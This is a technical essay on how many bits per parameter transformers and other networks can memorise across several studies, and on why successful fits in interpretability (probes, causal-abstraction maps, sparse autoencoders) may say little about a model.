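Every run had the same number of steps, so sequences in large datasets came up less often:

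exposures = steps × batch size / number of sequences.

Training for a million steps on 2,048 sequences per step gives 2.048 billion exposures in total. That is 128,000 exposures per sequence for a dataset of 16,000 sequences, but only 256 for a dataset of 8 million. Models trained on the largest datasets memorised fewer bits than those trained on the smaller ones, even though the largest datasets contained far more to memorise. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding of 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures and 2 bits after 1,000, since 256 lies between the two. Morris and colleagues also expected the models in these runs to memorise more with further training.

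The low readings do not affect the published figure, because it uses the best dataset size for each model. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest model holds 72 million bits, which is the content of about 102,000 sequences. In a dataset of that size, each sequence gets about 20,000 exposures, and it would still get thousands if the dataset were several times larger. Filling a model with a billion parameters would take about 5.1 million sequences, and under the same training schedule each would get only 400 exposures. The measured bits per parameter would probably fall, even if the model could hold just as much per parameter.

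The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits has several possible causes. In most runs, Morris and colleagues showed their models the data many more times. They also counted every token, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time between the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

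### Is 3.6 bits a floor or a ceiling?

Morris and colleagues describe their result in two incompatible ways. They note that gradient descent may miss the best parameters, so they are "only ever" measuring a lower bound on capacity. Elsewhere they say the models show a clear upper bound on memorisation, by which they mean the plateau.

The design supports the lower bound, but the plateau shows only that larger datasets did not get more bits into the model under this training procedure. Morris and colleagues define capacity as a property of the learning algorithm, and under that definition 3.6 bits is a direct estimate of what their procedure achieves in a million steps.

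The only proved upper bound on storage is the number of bits in each parameter. Raising the precision from 16 to 32 bits doubled this bound, but measured storage rose by only 9%. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rounding trained parameters from 16 bits to 8 hardly reduced the stored knowledge, while rounding to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. Training evidently leaves much of the available precision unused, but these results do not show whether a better procedure could use it.

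Later work has begun to test how much the figures depend on training. Basareh and colleagues gave each fact up to 40,000 exposures and argue that short training and limited tuning lowered the earlier counts. Tan and colleagues reached 3.95 bits per parameter when they trained all the parameters of a small model.

### The same method at 0.8 bits

The method gives a much lower number in a different setting. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured how many random labels small transformers can store. Their models had two layers and between about 5,500 and 21,000 parameters. Each example consisted of four random tokens and one of 115 possible labels, which carries 6.8 bits. They trained on eight dataset sizes, from 1,000 to 9,300 examples, and took the largest number of bits each model stored. This maximum grew by 0.785 bits for every additional parameter.

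Several choices probably lowered this number. Strong weight decay pulled the parameters towards zero, and dropout randomly switched off a fifth of the activity in part of the network at each step. Both make it harder to store arbitrary details. Runs ended after 5,000 passes through the data, or earlier if the loss had not improved noticeably for 100 passes. The task also differed, since the models had to store only one label per example instead of a whole sequence.

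Song and Ye wanted to compare how fast models memorise and how fast they generalise under one training recipe, so they needed the capacity that this recipe reaches. They write that each maximum is an achieved value, "not an architecture-wide capacity upper bound". The figure of 0.785 is therefore not a constant of transformers, since Morris and colleagues had already shown that more than four times as much is possible.

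| Study | What the model stores | Exposures | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 100 | About 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts in biographies | 1,000 | 2 to 2.3 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | Random sequences | 256 for 8 million sequences, 128,000 for 16,000 | 3.51 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | Random sequences | Not compared | 3.83 |
| Song and Ye | Random labels | Up to 5,000 | 0.785 |

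### Uses that need a ceiling

A lower bound is enough for some purposes. Allen-Zhu and Li multiply 2 bits per parameter by 7 billion parameters and predict that a model of that size can store 14 billion bits, more than they estimate English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. The prediction is for a model 14 times the size of their largest and assumes about 1,000 exposures per fact, but it would still hold if the true capacity were higher.

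Other arguments need an upper bound on storage. Tan and colleagues, for example, want to know how much private training data someone could reveal by sharing a small trained module. The most that their training managed to store is not an upper bound, because another procedure might store more.

The same problem arises when people try to infer the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tests models on 1,400 questions about facts, many of them obscure, and argues that a model which knows more facts must have more parameters to store them. The argument assumes that a model with N parameters stores "at most" about 2N bits. A model that had stored 2 trillion bits of facts would then need at least a trillion parameters, or 556 billion at 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure that Li also cites. Neither minimum is certain, because both constants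 are lower bounds on what a parameter can hold. For 16-bit parameters, the proved ceiling is 16 bits each, which guarantees a minimum of only 125 billion parameters.

Li's published size estimates come from a regression on 93 open models of known size and do not depend on this step. In the regression, accuracy on the questions rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Li estimates a closed model's size as the size at which an open model would match its score. This assumes that closed models store and report facts about as efficiently as open ones, but it does not require knowing the maximum. The 90% prediction interval runs from about a third of the estimate to about three times the estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

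The regression also has trouble separating what a model stores from what it shows. It estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 has 236 billion parameters and the earlier Opus 4.5 has 892 billion. Li does not conclude that the models shrank, because the later ones decline to answer far more often, and a refusal scores the same as a wrong answer.

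## Longer training and better tuning: do the bit counts hold?

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter come from training runs of a fixed length. If they are the most a parameter can hold, longer training and better tuning should hardly change them. Several studies have now varied the training, and in the most careful one, some counts rose by half when training lasted 16 times as long and were still rising slowly at the end.

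### Complete results at several training lengths

Tan and colleagues measured LoRA adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. LoRA replaces a frozen matrix W with

W + (a/r) BA,

where a is a fixed number, B has r columns and A has r rows. Training changes only A and B. The number r, called the rank, sets the size of the adapter. For a matrix with 192 inputs and 768 outputs, which has 147,456 entries, a rank-5 adapter has 5 × (192 + 768) = 4,800. The team trained such adapters on random sequences of 704 bits and counted the stored bits in the way the previous section describes. Most of the long runs used a small frozen model with 2.2 million parameters, which the team had first trained on Wikipedia text.

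Training lengths are hard to compare fairly because most runs lower the learning rate gradually until the planned last step. Halfway through, the rate is still high, so a measurement taken then understates what a run planned to end there would have reached. Tan and colleagues avoided this problem without starting a new run for every length.

1. After a short warm-up, they trained at a constant learning rate.
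2. For a budget of S steps, they copied the run at step 0.8S.
3. In the copy, they lowered the learning rate steadily to zero over the remaining 0.2S steps, and then counted the stored bits.
4. The original run continued at the constant rate until it was time for the next copy.

Each copy has been trained exactly as it would have been in a complete run of S steps. The schedule comes from *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024), which found that it matched a well-tuned conventional schedule at several training lengths.

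The table gives the stored bits per trainable parameter on the 2.2-million-parameter model.

| What training adjusts | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
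| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |
| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
| 190 vectors in front of the input | 36,000 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

For the adapters and the whole model, the bit counts at 16,000 steps were 14 to 34% below those at 256,000. The shorter runs were still reasonable by the standards of this field. In 16,000 steps, the rank-5 adapter was trained on each of its 872 sequences about 9,400 times, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li stopped at 1,000 exposures.

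Larger datasets made much less difference. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits from 2,048 sequences, the same from 4,096, and 653,000 from 8,192. Varying only the dataset size would have produced a convincing plateau at any of these training lengths, but at a different height for each.

### How much more would further training add?

Doubling the training from 16,000 to 32,000 steps raised the bit counts by 5 to 17%. Doubling it from 128,000 to 256,000 steps raised them by 2 to 4% for most configurations and by 6 to 7% for the rank-1 and attention-only adapters. Tan and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds.

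A few percent per doubling of training length can add up. If every further doubling added 4%, ten of them would raise the bit count by 48%. If the next doubling added 2% and each one after that added half as much as the one before, all further doublings together would add only about 4%. The smaller figure is more plausible because growth has been slowing, but the last few measurements aren't enough to be sure.

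Song and Ye provide a reason to expect slow growth of this kind. They timed how long small transformers took to memorise random labels and found that the number of passes through the data was about

T = 12 × exp(11.1 f),

where f is the size of the dataset as a fraction of the model's measured capacity. The formula fits values of f from 0.02 to 0.51. Solving it for f shows that each doubling of T raises f by (ln 2)/11.1, or about 0.06. Twice as much training therefore lets a model memorise a dataset that is larger by 6% of its capacity. That is similar to the growth in the adapter experiments, although the two set-ups differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

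The formula also suggests that Song and Ye's capacity estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter is too low. Memorising a dataset at 54% of that capacity would take 5,000 passes, the maximum in their capacity runs. When the number of passes needed rises this steeply with each further bit, any fixed maximum ends training before the model memorises the last bits.

The Qwen2.5 language models had much less training in Tan and colleagues' experiments. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps, 2.39 after 32,000 and 2.53 after 64,000. Because the batches were smaller and there were 3,200 sequences, the model had seen each sequence only 320 times after 16,000 steps. Tan and colleagues estimate that a rank-16 adapter on a model with 7 billion parameters could hold about 10 megabytes of incompressible data, at 2 bits for each of the adapter's 40 million parameters.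 This estimate extrapolates to a much larger model, but the low number of exposures suggests that 2 bits per parameter is cautious.

### Rankings that hold and rankings that don't

The configurations kept the same order at every training length, so even the 16,000-step runs would have shown which stored more per parameter, but they would have been misleading about how much more. The rank-16 adapter stored 96% as much per parameter as the whole model after 16,000 steps, but only 86% as much after 256,000. The advantage of MLP adapters over attention adapters of about the same size shrank from 93% to 51%, which suggests that part of the early difference was in how fast they learned rather than in their capacity.

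The order may also depend on the learning rate, which Tan and colleagues varied much less than the training length. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, an attention adapter trained at a rate of 0.003 had stored 21% of 1,200 sequences after 4,000 steps, but none after 8,000 or 16,000. At a rate of 0.001, it reached 0.53 bits per parameter. The matching MLP adapter stored about 2.3 bits per parameter at both rates. The paper's claim that MLP adapters store more than four times as much on this model therefore depends on how well these two rates suited the attention adapter, and the team acknowledges that other settings might narrow the gap. The drop to zero after 4,000 steps also shows that longer training is guaranteed to do at least as well only if the experimenter keeps the best result so far.

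Rankings of adapter types by accuracy have the same weakness. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) tested plain LoRA and proposed improvements to it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At a learning rate of one millionth, the variant LoRA-GA scored 64.06 and plain LoRA scored 52.82. Such gains often disappeared when the comparison covered a full range of learning rates, because plain LoRA starts with much smaller gradients and needs a higher rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) retested ten LoRA methods and concluded that poorly chosen learning rates had created a false impression of progress.

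A fixed learning rate can also distort capacity measurements across model sizes. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained transformers of many sizes on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits, all at a learning rate of 0.001. Capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters at each of the three points in training where they measured it, but it was only 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. The largest models failed to converge at this learning rate, so they were left out of the main comparison. Some sequences were also far more common than others, and the rarest appeared only about 40 times in the longest runs.

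The counting rule was also rough. Nguyen and colleagues credited the model with all 100 bits of a sequence once it predicted 90% of them correctly, and with none before that. Their figures could therefore be too high or too low, so they are not strict lower bounds.

The researchers' main finding complicates the use of exposures as a measure of training. After 40,000 steps, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones. The models forgot the old set but learned the new one faster than they had learned the first, and the largest one-layer model memorised some sequences after a single exposure. The models had evidently learned how to memorise, so they can store more from a hundred exposures late in training than from a hundred at the start.

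### Zero bits, and 0.71 bits

Some of the lowest bit counts in the adapter experiments provide almost no evidence about capacity. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, for example, the rank-1 adapter stored 2.22 bits per parameter when trained on 3,200 sequences, but zero when trained on 6,400.

A model trained on ordinary text is worse than uniform guessing at predicting random tokens. Qwen2.5-0.5B needs 1,068 bits on average to encode a random sequence that contains 704. The measure counts only the bits saved below 704, so an adapter first has to remove the extra 364 bits. With 6,400 sequences, training brought unseen random sequences down to about 840 bits, so the adapter had learned roughly which tokens to expect. None of the training sequences fell below 704 bits, so the count was zero.

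The adapter could almost certainly have stored more in total when trained on 6,400 sequences. If it had stored half of them as well as it stored the 3,200, its total would have been at least as high as with 3,200, because a badly predicted sequence counts as zero, not as a negative number. But training minimises the average codelength over all the sequences, so it can lead to a small improvement on every sequence instead of storing half of them well. The published capacities use the best dataset size for each adapter, so they don't include these zeros.

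In the second case, Tan and colleagues attached the same rank-16 adapter to the frozen model trained on Wikipedia text and to a frozen copy with random weights. After 64,000 steps, the adapter stored 2.80 bits per parameter on the trained model and 0.71 on the random one. This appears to show that an adapter needs the features a model learns in training.

The random model had a simpler problem. Its output layer was so weak that the highest logit it could give any token was about 3.8, while the other 2,047 logits stayed near zero. The highest possible probability for a token was therefore

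e^3.8 / (e^3.8 + 2,047) ≈ 0.02.

Even a perfectly placed update would have needed about 5.5 bits to encode each token, so it could have saved only half of the 11 bits.

Tan and colleagues added one trainable number that multiplies all the logits. With this addition, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter on the random model and 2.96 on the trained model. Without it, the adapter had stored more on the trained model. These were single runs, but four other adapters also stored more on the random model with the extra number than on the trained model without it.

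The fixed output scale had made the search space too narrow, in the sense used in the opening section, and longer training could not have removed the limit on each token. That limit explains only part of the result, because half the bits in this dataset would still have come to 3.7 per parameter. A weak output layer presumably also makes each bit harder to store, since the model's internal activity has to point more precisely at the right token to give it the same probability.

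### The smallest network that holds a set of facts

As mentioned in the section on proofs, Basareh and colleagues searched for the narrowest one-layer transformer that can learn a set of random facts. They covered 11 dataset sizes, from 45 to 49,920 facts. A transformer's width, d, is the length of the vectors it works with. The facts had the form "Paris, capital of, France", but with random answers. With n entities and three relations, there were N = 3n facts.

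For each of two learning-rate schedules, an automatic tuner tried 60 combinations of settings such as the learning rate, the weight decay and the length of the final decay. For each combination, the team tested three seeds, halved the width from 32 until a run failed, and then narrowed down the smallest width that worked. A run succeeded if the model got every fact right for 50 consecutive steps within 40,000 steps after warm-up. Every step used the whole dataset, because random batches had caused sudden jumps in the loss that made networks look too small.

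The smallest width found for 49,920 facts was 19, so the true minimum is at most 19. A network of width 1 would have 16,670 parameters. At 32 bits each, these can hold at most 533,000 bits, but the facts contain 700,000. The true minimum for random facts is therefore almost certainly between 2 and 19.

The quality of the search changed the conclusions completely. When the team tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the width grew as N to the power 0.73 to 0.77, so ten times as many facts needed a network more than five times as wide. With the full search, the growth was logarithmic:

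d = 2.756 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

When N was large, a tenfold increase in the number of facts now added only about six to the width. A statistical test rejected a power law, but only when the data included sets of 12,480 facts or more.

The limited search had also hidden the transformers' ability to exploit regularities in the facts they memorised. Some datasets had symmetric relations, such as being siblings, so half the facts followed from the other half. In others, one relation combined the other two. With the limited search, these structured datasets needed networks as wide as random ones did, but with the full search they needed narrower networks from 360 facts upwards.

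Basareh and colleagues attribute the change to better tuning, but the two searches also differed in batch size. The limited search varied it, while the full search always used the whole dataset. The team found that switching to full batches considerably lowered the minimum width by itself, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from better tuning and how much from full batches.

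### Counting every parameter

The paper's main claim, that memorisation capacity grows exponentially with width, is compatible with a constant number of bits per parameter. This is because each entity in these experiments has its own row in the embedding table, so the table grows with the dataset. The table's share of all parameters rose from 25% for 45 facts to 99% for 49,920.

Suppose that a network stores c bits in each parameter and that nearly all of its parameters are in this table. The table has about N/3 rows of d numbers, and the facts contain N log₂ n bits, so

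N log₂ n = c × (N/3) × d, and therefore d = 3 log₂ n / c.

The number of facts cancels except inside the logarithm. With c = 2.2 and the 16,640 entities of the largest dataset, the formula gives a width of 19.1, and the search found 19. A constant number of bits per parameter therefore predicts the logarithmic growth when the table grows with the data. Basareh and colleagues also report a total count of 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for all datasets of 1,560 facts or more. This is close to the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li found with far fewer exposures.

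Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain how such a narrow network can work in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They proved that a width proportional to R log N is enough for N subjects with R relations each. In their construction, each subject's vector contains the codes of its R answers, and a small MLP selects the one asked for. The total parameter count remains similar to that of other schemes.

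Their experiments support this account. The required width grew logarithmically with N when the embeddings were trainable, but as a power of N when they were random and frozen, with an exponent of about one half if the MLP widened along with the vectors. The team also froze a trained MLP and wrote new subject vectors for a new set of facts. The network answered many of the new questions without further training, so the MLP had learned to select answers and was not storing the facts.

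Another experiment by Basareh and colleagues is an even better test because it keeps the number of facts at 9,216 and varies the number of entities. The last column is calculated from their widths and counts every parameter.

| Entities | Relations | Smallest width found | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9,216 | 1 | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| 3,072 | 3 | 15.3 | 2.1 |
| 576 | 16 | 38.0 | 2.1 |
| 96 | 96 | 45.0 | 1.8 |

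The bits per parameter hardly changed as the width varied by a factor of more than seven. In the last row, the embedding table holds only about a quarter of the parameters, so the rest of the network must be storing facts too. If the vocabulary stayed fixed while the number of facts N grew, and the model still stored about 2 bits per parameter, the width would eventually have to grow roughly as √N. The team has not tested this case.

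Two bits per parameter is still not a ceiling. Requiring every fact to be right is a strict test, since the last few facts are the hardest to fit. Basareh and colleagues repeated the search with another architecture, OLMo-3, which memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, compared with a width of 14.3 for the GPT-2 design. Those facts contain 68,780 bits, or about 5.3 bits per parameter if the network uses one embedding table for both input and output, as their GPT-2 version does, and about 2.7 if it uses two. Both figures are above the 2.2 that might have looked like a limit.

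### Depth and late convergence

Basareh and colleagues also fixed the width at 8 and searched for the largest dataset that networks of different depths could memorise. A network with one layer memorised 730 facts, one with two layers 1,580, one with four layers 2,560 and one with sixteen layers 4,850. They conclude that, within a fixed training budget, capacity grows more slowly than the number of layers.

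Successful one-layer runs typically finished after 51% of the allowed steps. With two or more layers, they typically took between 77 and 91%, so slightly larger datasets may have failed only because time ran out. Training also became less stable as layers were added. The share of runs that reached 100% accuracy but could not hold it rose from 2.9% with one layer to 10.3% with eight. The team suggests that a larger training budget could raise the results for deeper networks.

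The embedding table affects this comparison too, because a larger dataset requires a larger table. When every parameter is counted, the networks stored 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer, 2.4 with two or four, and 1.9 with sixteen. The sixteen-layer networks used their parameters almost as well as the one-layer networks, and the decline after four layers is small enough that late convergence could explain it. Repeating the search with two or three times the budget would test this.

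### An earlier case: recurrent networks

Researchers were asking whether a network holds less information or only learns more slowly before the transformer became successful. *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo, 2016) studied recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a summary forward. Researchers already knew that gated designs such as the LSTM, which have extra components that control what to keep, usually did better than plain recurrent networks. Many assumed that the gated designs were more powerful.

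Collins and colleagues trained six designs to give random yes-or-no labels to random inputs. If a network gets a share p of b labels right, it has stored

b × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)] bits.

Getting 90% of 1,000 labels right counts as 531 bits. An automatic tuner chose the number of labels along with 10 to 27 other settings, typically using hundreds to thousands of full training runs for each combination of design, size and depth.

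After this tuning, all the designs stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, averaging about 5. The plain network stored slightly more than the gated ones, but it needed far more tuning to reach a good result on two harder tasks, counting brackets and adding numbers. Its deeper versions never matched the gated networks on these tasks. With 1,000 random settings on the bracket task, training failed outright for 21.5% of the one-layer plain networks and 12.0% of the LSTMs. Collins and colleagues concluded that many earlier comparisons had mostly measured how easy the designs were to train.

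The average of 5 bits is higher than either of the well-known transformer figures, but the networks and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. It is also not a maximum. The plain network's best loss on the addition task was still falling after more than 2,400 complete training runs. Collins and colleagues used what they describe as millennia of processor time, but still wrote that they "cannot claim that we perfectly trained any of the models".

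## Interpretability: when a successful fit says little about the model

A successful storage experiment shows that a solution exists, which is what the experiment tests. Interpretability researchers use similar searches for a different purpose, to work out what happens inside trained networks. A researcher fits a small classifier or a map to a frozen network's activations (the numbers that its layers compute from an input) and concludes from a successful fit that the network represents grammar, for example, or follows a certain algorithm. But the classifier or map may have learned the grammar or the algorithm itself, in which case the fit doesn't show that the network had.

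The opening section used r for the probability that a search succeeds when there is something to find. Here we also need f, the probability that it succeeds when the network lacks the property in question. Starting from even odds, the probability that the network has the property after a success is

r / (r + f).

With r = 0.9 and f = 0.1 this is 90%, but with f = 0.8 it is only 53%. In the storage experiments f is zero, since no search can find a vector that doesn't exist. In interpretability f can be close to 1, and then a success provides almost no evidence. Restricting the search lowers f but usually lowers r too, so the search may miss something that is there.

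### A vector that recites a passage but cannot replace it

The HellaSwag test by Tarasov and colleagues in the opening section suggests that a vector can make a model reproduce a whole passage without giving the model the passage's content in compressed form. The vector lowered the accuracy of SmolLM2-1.7B even though the passage stayed in the input. The drop was larger for Llama-3.1-8B, from 61.9% to 40.8%, where guessing gives 25%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 63.5% to 43.3%. These scores cover only the roughly 98% of vectors that reproduced their context perfectly under teacher forcing, so failed compression does not explain the drops.

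The vector was also a poor substitute for the passage. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 34.6% on HellaSwag and 22.9% on the harder ARC-Challenge questions when given only the vector, compared with 52.4% and 36.7% when given the text.

The damage was worse when the model had to write its answer. On 512 questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, Llama-3.1-8B normally scored 63.2% after seeing five worked examples. With a vector that encoded the examples and the question, it gave no answer that the scoring program could read, so it scored zero. With a vector that encoded only the examples, it scored 48.1%. With a random vector in the same position, it still scored 62.7%. Across the four models tested, a random vector never lowered the score by more than 4.3 percentage points.

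The random control shows that an unfamiliar vector in the input is not enough to cause the collapse. It doesn't show which feature of the optimised vector is responsible, and Tarasov and colleagues report this control only for MMLU. An optimised vector may be much longer than a random one, because optimisation can move it far from its starting point. Two stricter controls would be a random vector of the same length and a vector optimised for a different passage.

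It also makes little sense to call any one of these vectors the model's representation of the passage. Runs with different learning rates on the same text reached equally good vectors that were far apart, as mentioned earlier, and lay in very different directions from their common starting point. The cosine of the angle between two such directions (1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle) averaged between 0.04 and 0.24 in the four models tested. Runs with independent starting points, which the team did not compare, might differ even more.

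In one example, the team changed a text to lower case after its first 64 tokens. This barely changes the meaning, but the search took a markedly different path from that point on. The vector seems to depend more on the exact tokens than on their meaning, which is unsurprising because the loss is based only on the exact tokens.

A small test suggests that a different loss might help, though the improvement could easily be chance. The team compressed each of 16 32-token passages into a vector and let SmolLM2-1.7B continue past the end of the passage with only that vector as input. Another language model judged 8 of the 16 continuations coherent. When the loss also kept SmolLM2's internal activity close to normal, the judge rated 10 coherent, although both kinds of vector restored the passages equally well.

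### Where the vector does its damage

In some layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the vector receives between 20% and 60% of all the attention. This could explain the lower scores, because it leaves less attention for the text. Tarasov and colleagues tested this explanation with attention knockout, blocking attention from all other positions to the vector at chosen layers and changing nothing else. They then measured HellaSwag accuracy and how well the model still reproduced the passage.

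Blocking a single early layer made the model much worse at reproducing the passage but did not lower HellaSwag accuracy, which rose slightly in some cases. Blocking any single late layer, where the vector attracts the most attention, changed almost nothing.

The team also blocked several layers at once. When they worked forwards from the first layer, blocking the first several was enough to return HellaSwag accuracy to its normal level, but the model could no longer reproduce the passage. When they worked backwards from the last layer, accuracy stayed low until the block reached the early layers. Late attention to the vector is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the damage. Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B behaved the same way.

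The attention measurements alone had pointed to the wrong layers. The knockout test shows that the damage comes from what other positions read from the vector in the early layers, but it doesn't identify which computation this disrupts. Recitation depends on the same layers, and the test can't show whether a vector could produce it without the damage.

### Probes and control tasks

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a frozen network's activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe predicts well on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. Many people have drawn the stronger conclusion that the network itself has computed the property.

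Recovering a property from a model's activations with a probe doesn't show that the model has computed that property, because a powerful probe can compute it from much rawer information. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in exact arithmetic, a transformer with random weights almost surely gives different activations to different inputs. The activations therefore determine the whole input, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover any property of the text from them, even though the network has learned nothing.

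Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. In a control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random label and keeps it wherever it appears. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

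Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large probe predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and scores 94% on the control task, while a small probe scores 95% and 70%. The large probe is more accurate, but its selectivity is only 3 points, and it could have memorised most of what it predicts. The small probe's selectivity is 25 points, so it is better evidence that parts of speech are easy to read from the activations.

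Making the probe weaker leads to the opposite error, which is to miss information that is there. If one activation holds a bit a and another holds a bit b, a linear probe cannot tell whether a and b are equal, because it can only compare a weighted sum of activations with a threshold, though a probe with one hidden layer would be able to. Later work scored probes by the number of bits needed to transmit the labels with their help, or reported accuracy at several levels of probe complexity. Sutter and colleagues conclude that the field never settled how complex a probe should be.

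Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Alignment maps that fit any network

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Suppose a sentence introduces Juana and then Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to". The next word should be "Juana". One possible algorithm first determines whether the giver was mentioned first or second, then outputs the other name. If a network follows this algorithm, some part of its activations should hold the intermediate result. Replacing that part with the corresponding part from a sentence in which the first person is the giver should make the network output "Kristi" instead.

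The intermediate result may be spread over many neurons, so researchers first apply an alignment map, a reversible function that converts a layer's activations to new coordinates. They assign some of these coordinates to the intermediate result and test the map as follows.

1. Run the network on a second sentence, apply the map, and record the assigned coordinates.
2. Run the network on the first sentence, apply the map, and replace its assigned coordinates with the recorded ones.
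3. Reverse the map, let the network finish its computation, and compare its output with that of the algorithm after the same replacement.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of held-out cases in which the two outputs agree. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to train the map to increase this agreement while the network stays frozen. The original method allowed only rotations of the activations, which are linear. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear, and some networks appear to encode information non-linearly.

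Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map is unrestricted, the test accepts practically any algorithm for any network that solves the task. The proof assumes that different inputs give different activations at every layer, that for every possible output, each layer has some setting that produces it, and that the network has enough neurons in suitable layers to match the steps of the algorithm. It also assumes that the inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.

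The proof works because the map can do the computation itself. The activations identify the input, so the map can compute the intermediate result from them and write it into the assigned coordinates. After the replacement, the reversed map computes which output the algorithm now requires and returns an activation that makes the network produce it. The network contributes little more than a record of the input and a way to produce each output. The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that training could find it.

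Experiments show that training often finds a map that matches an algorithm to a model. Sutter and colleagues used reversible neural networks as non-linear maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, testing them on a task that involves completing sentences with the right name. The maps matched the algorithm perfectly to models of every size with random weights, which had learned nothing. They also matched it, though less well, to the fully trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learn the task.

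The 410-million-parameter model started to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear map with eight layers agreed almost perfectly with the algorithm at every stage, including before training began. A linear map's agreement rose roughly along with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify the intuition that this makes the linear map more trustworthy. Linear agreement was also sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

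Some searches in the same experiments were too weak. While the team was training a map for the random 31-million-parameter model, the loss stayed flat between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then fell suddenly. Someone who stopped at step 5,000 would have correctly concluded that the random model does not follow the algorithm, but only because the search had not yet found a map that fits despite this. The team also trained five versions of the largest model from different seeds. One of them learned the task, but the team found no map that fitted it and suspects that better tuning of the map would have helped.

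Another fit failed on a small network that takes two pairs of vectors and judges whether the vectors are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. One proposed algorithm copies the first vector as its intermediate result. By the theorem, a suitable map should exist if the assumptions hold, but the trained map agreed with the algorithm only about half the time. The network had probably not lost information about the first vector, because all 1.28 million activations that the team checked were different. When the team cut the map's training set from 1.28 million examples to 1,000, the map fitted over 99% of them, so it was apparently too small to fit the full set.

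### Are linear maps the answer?

Some researchers defend allowing only linear maps by arguing that language models mostly encode information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a 2025 discussion of which maps to allow, reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. It does cite small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that have clearly non-linear representations. It also mentions neuroscientists who consider even arbitrary linear maps too permissive.

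*Parasite Features* (2026) supports the neuroscientists' worry. It shows that some linear maps combine causally unrelated features into something that behaves like the variable the researcher was looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. But pure rotations failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map. Choosing a map therefore involves the same trade-off as choosing a probe. Even rotations are quite flexible, since a rotation of 1,024 coordinates has 523,776 adjustable numbers.

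*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out another limitation of perfect agreement. Such agreement shows that the network and the algorithm respond alike to matching changes, but not where in the network each variable is.

Sutter and colleagues don't recommend abandoning the method. They advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe the features are linear, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

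### Sparse autoencoders: codes that the encoder misses

Sparse autoencoders are a popular tool for finding features without first choosing a property or an algorithm to look for. They are based on the idea that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, and the activation vector x is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength.

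An autoencoder has an encoder, which estimates the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them:

s = σ(Ax + b), and x ≈ Ds + c,

where σ is a simple function such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of D are the directions of the features, and together they form the dictionary. Training adjusts A, b, D and c to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping most of the strengths at zero.

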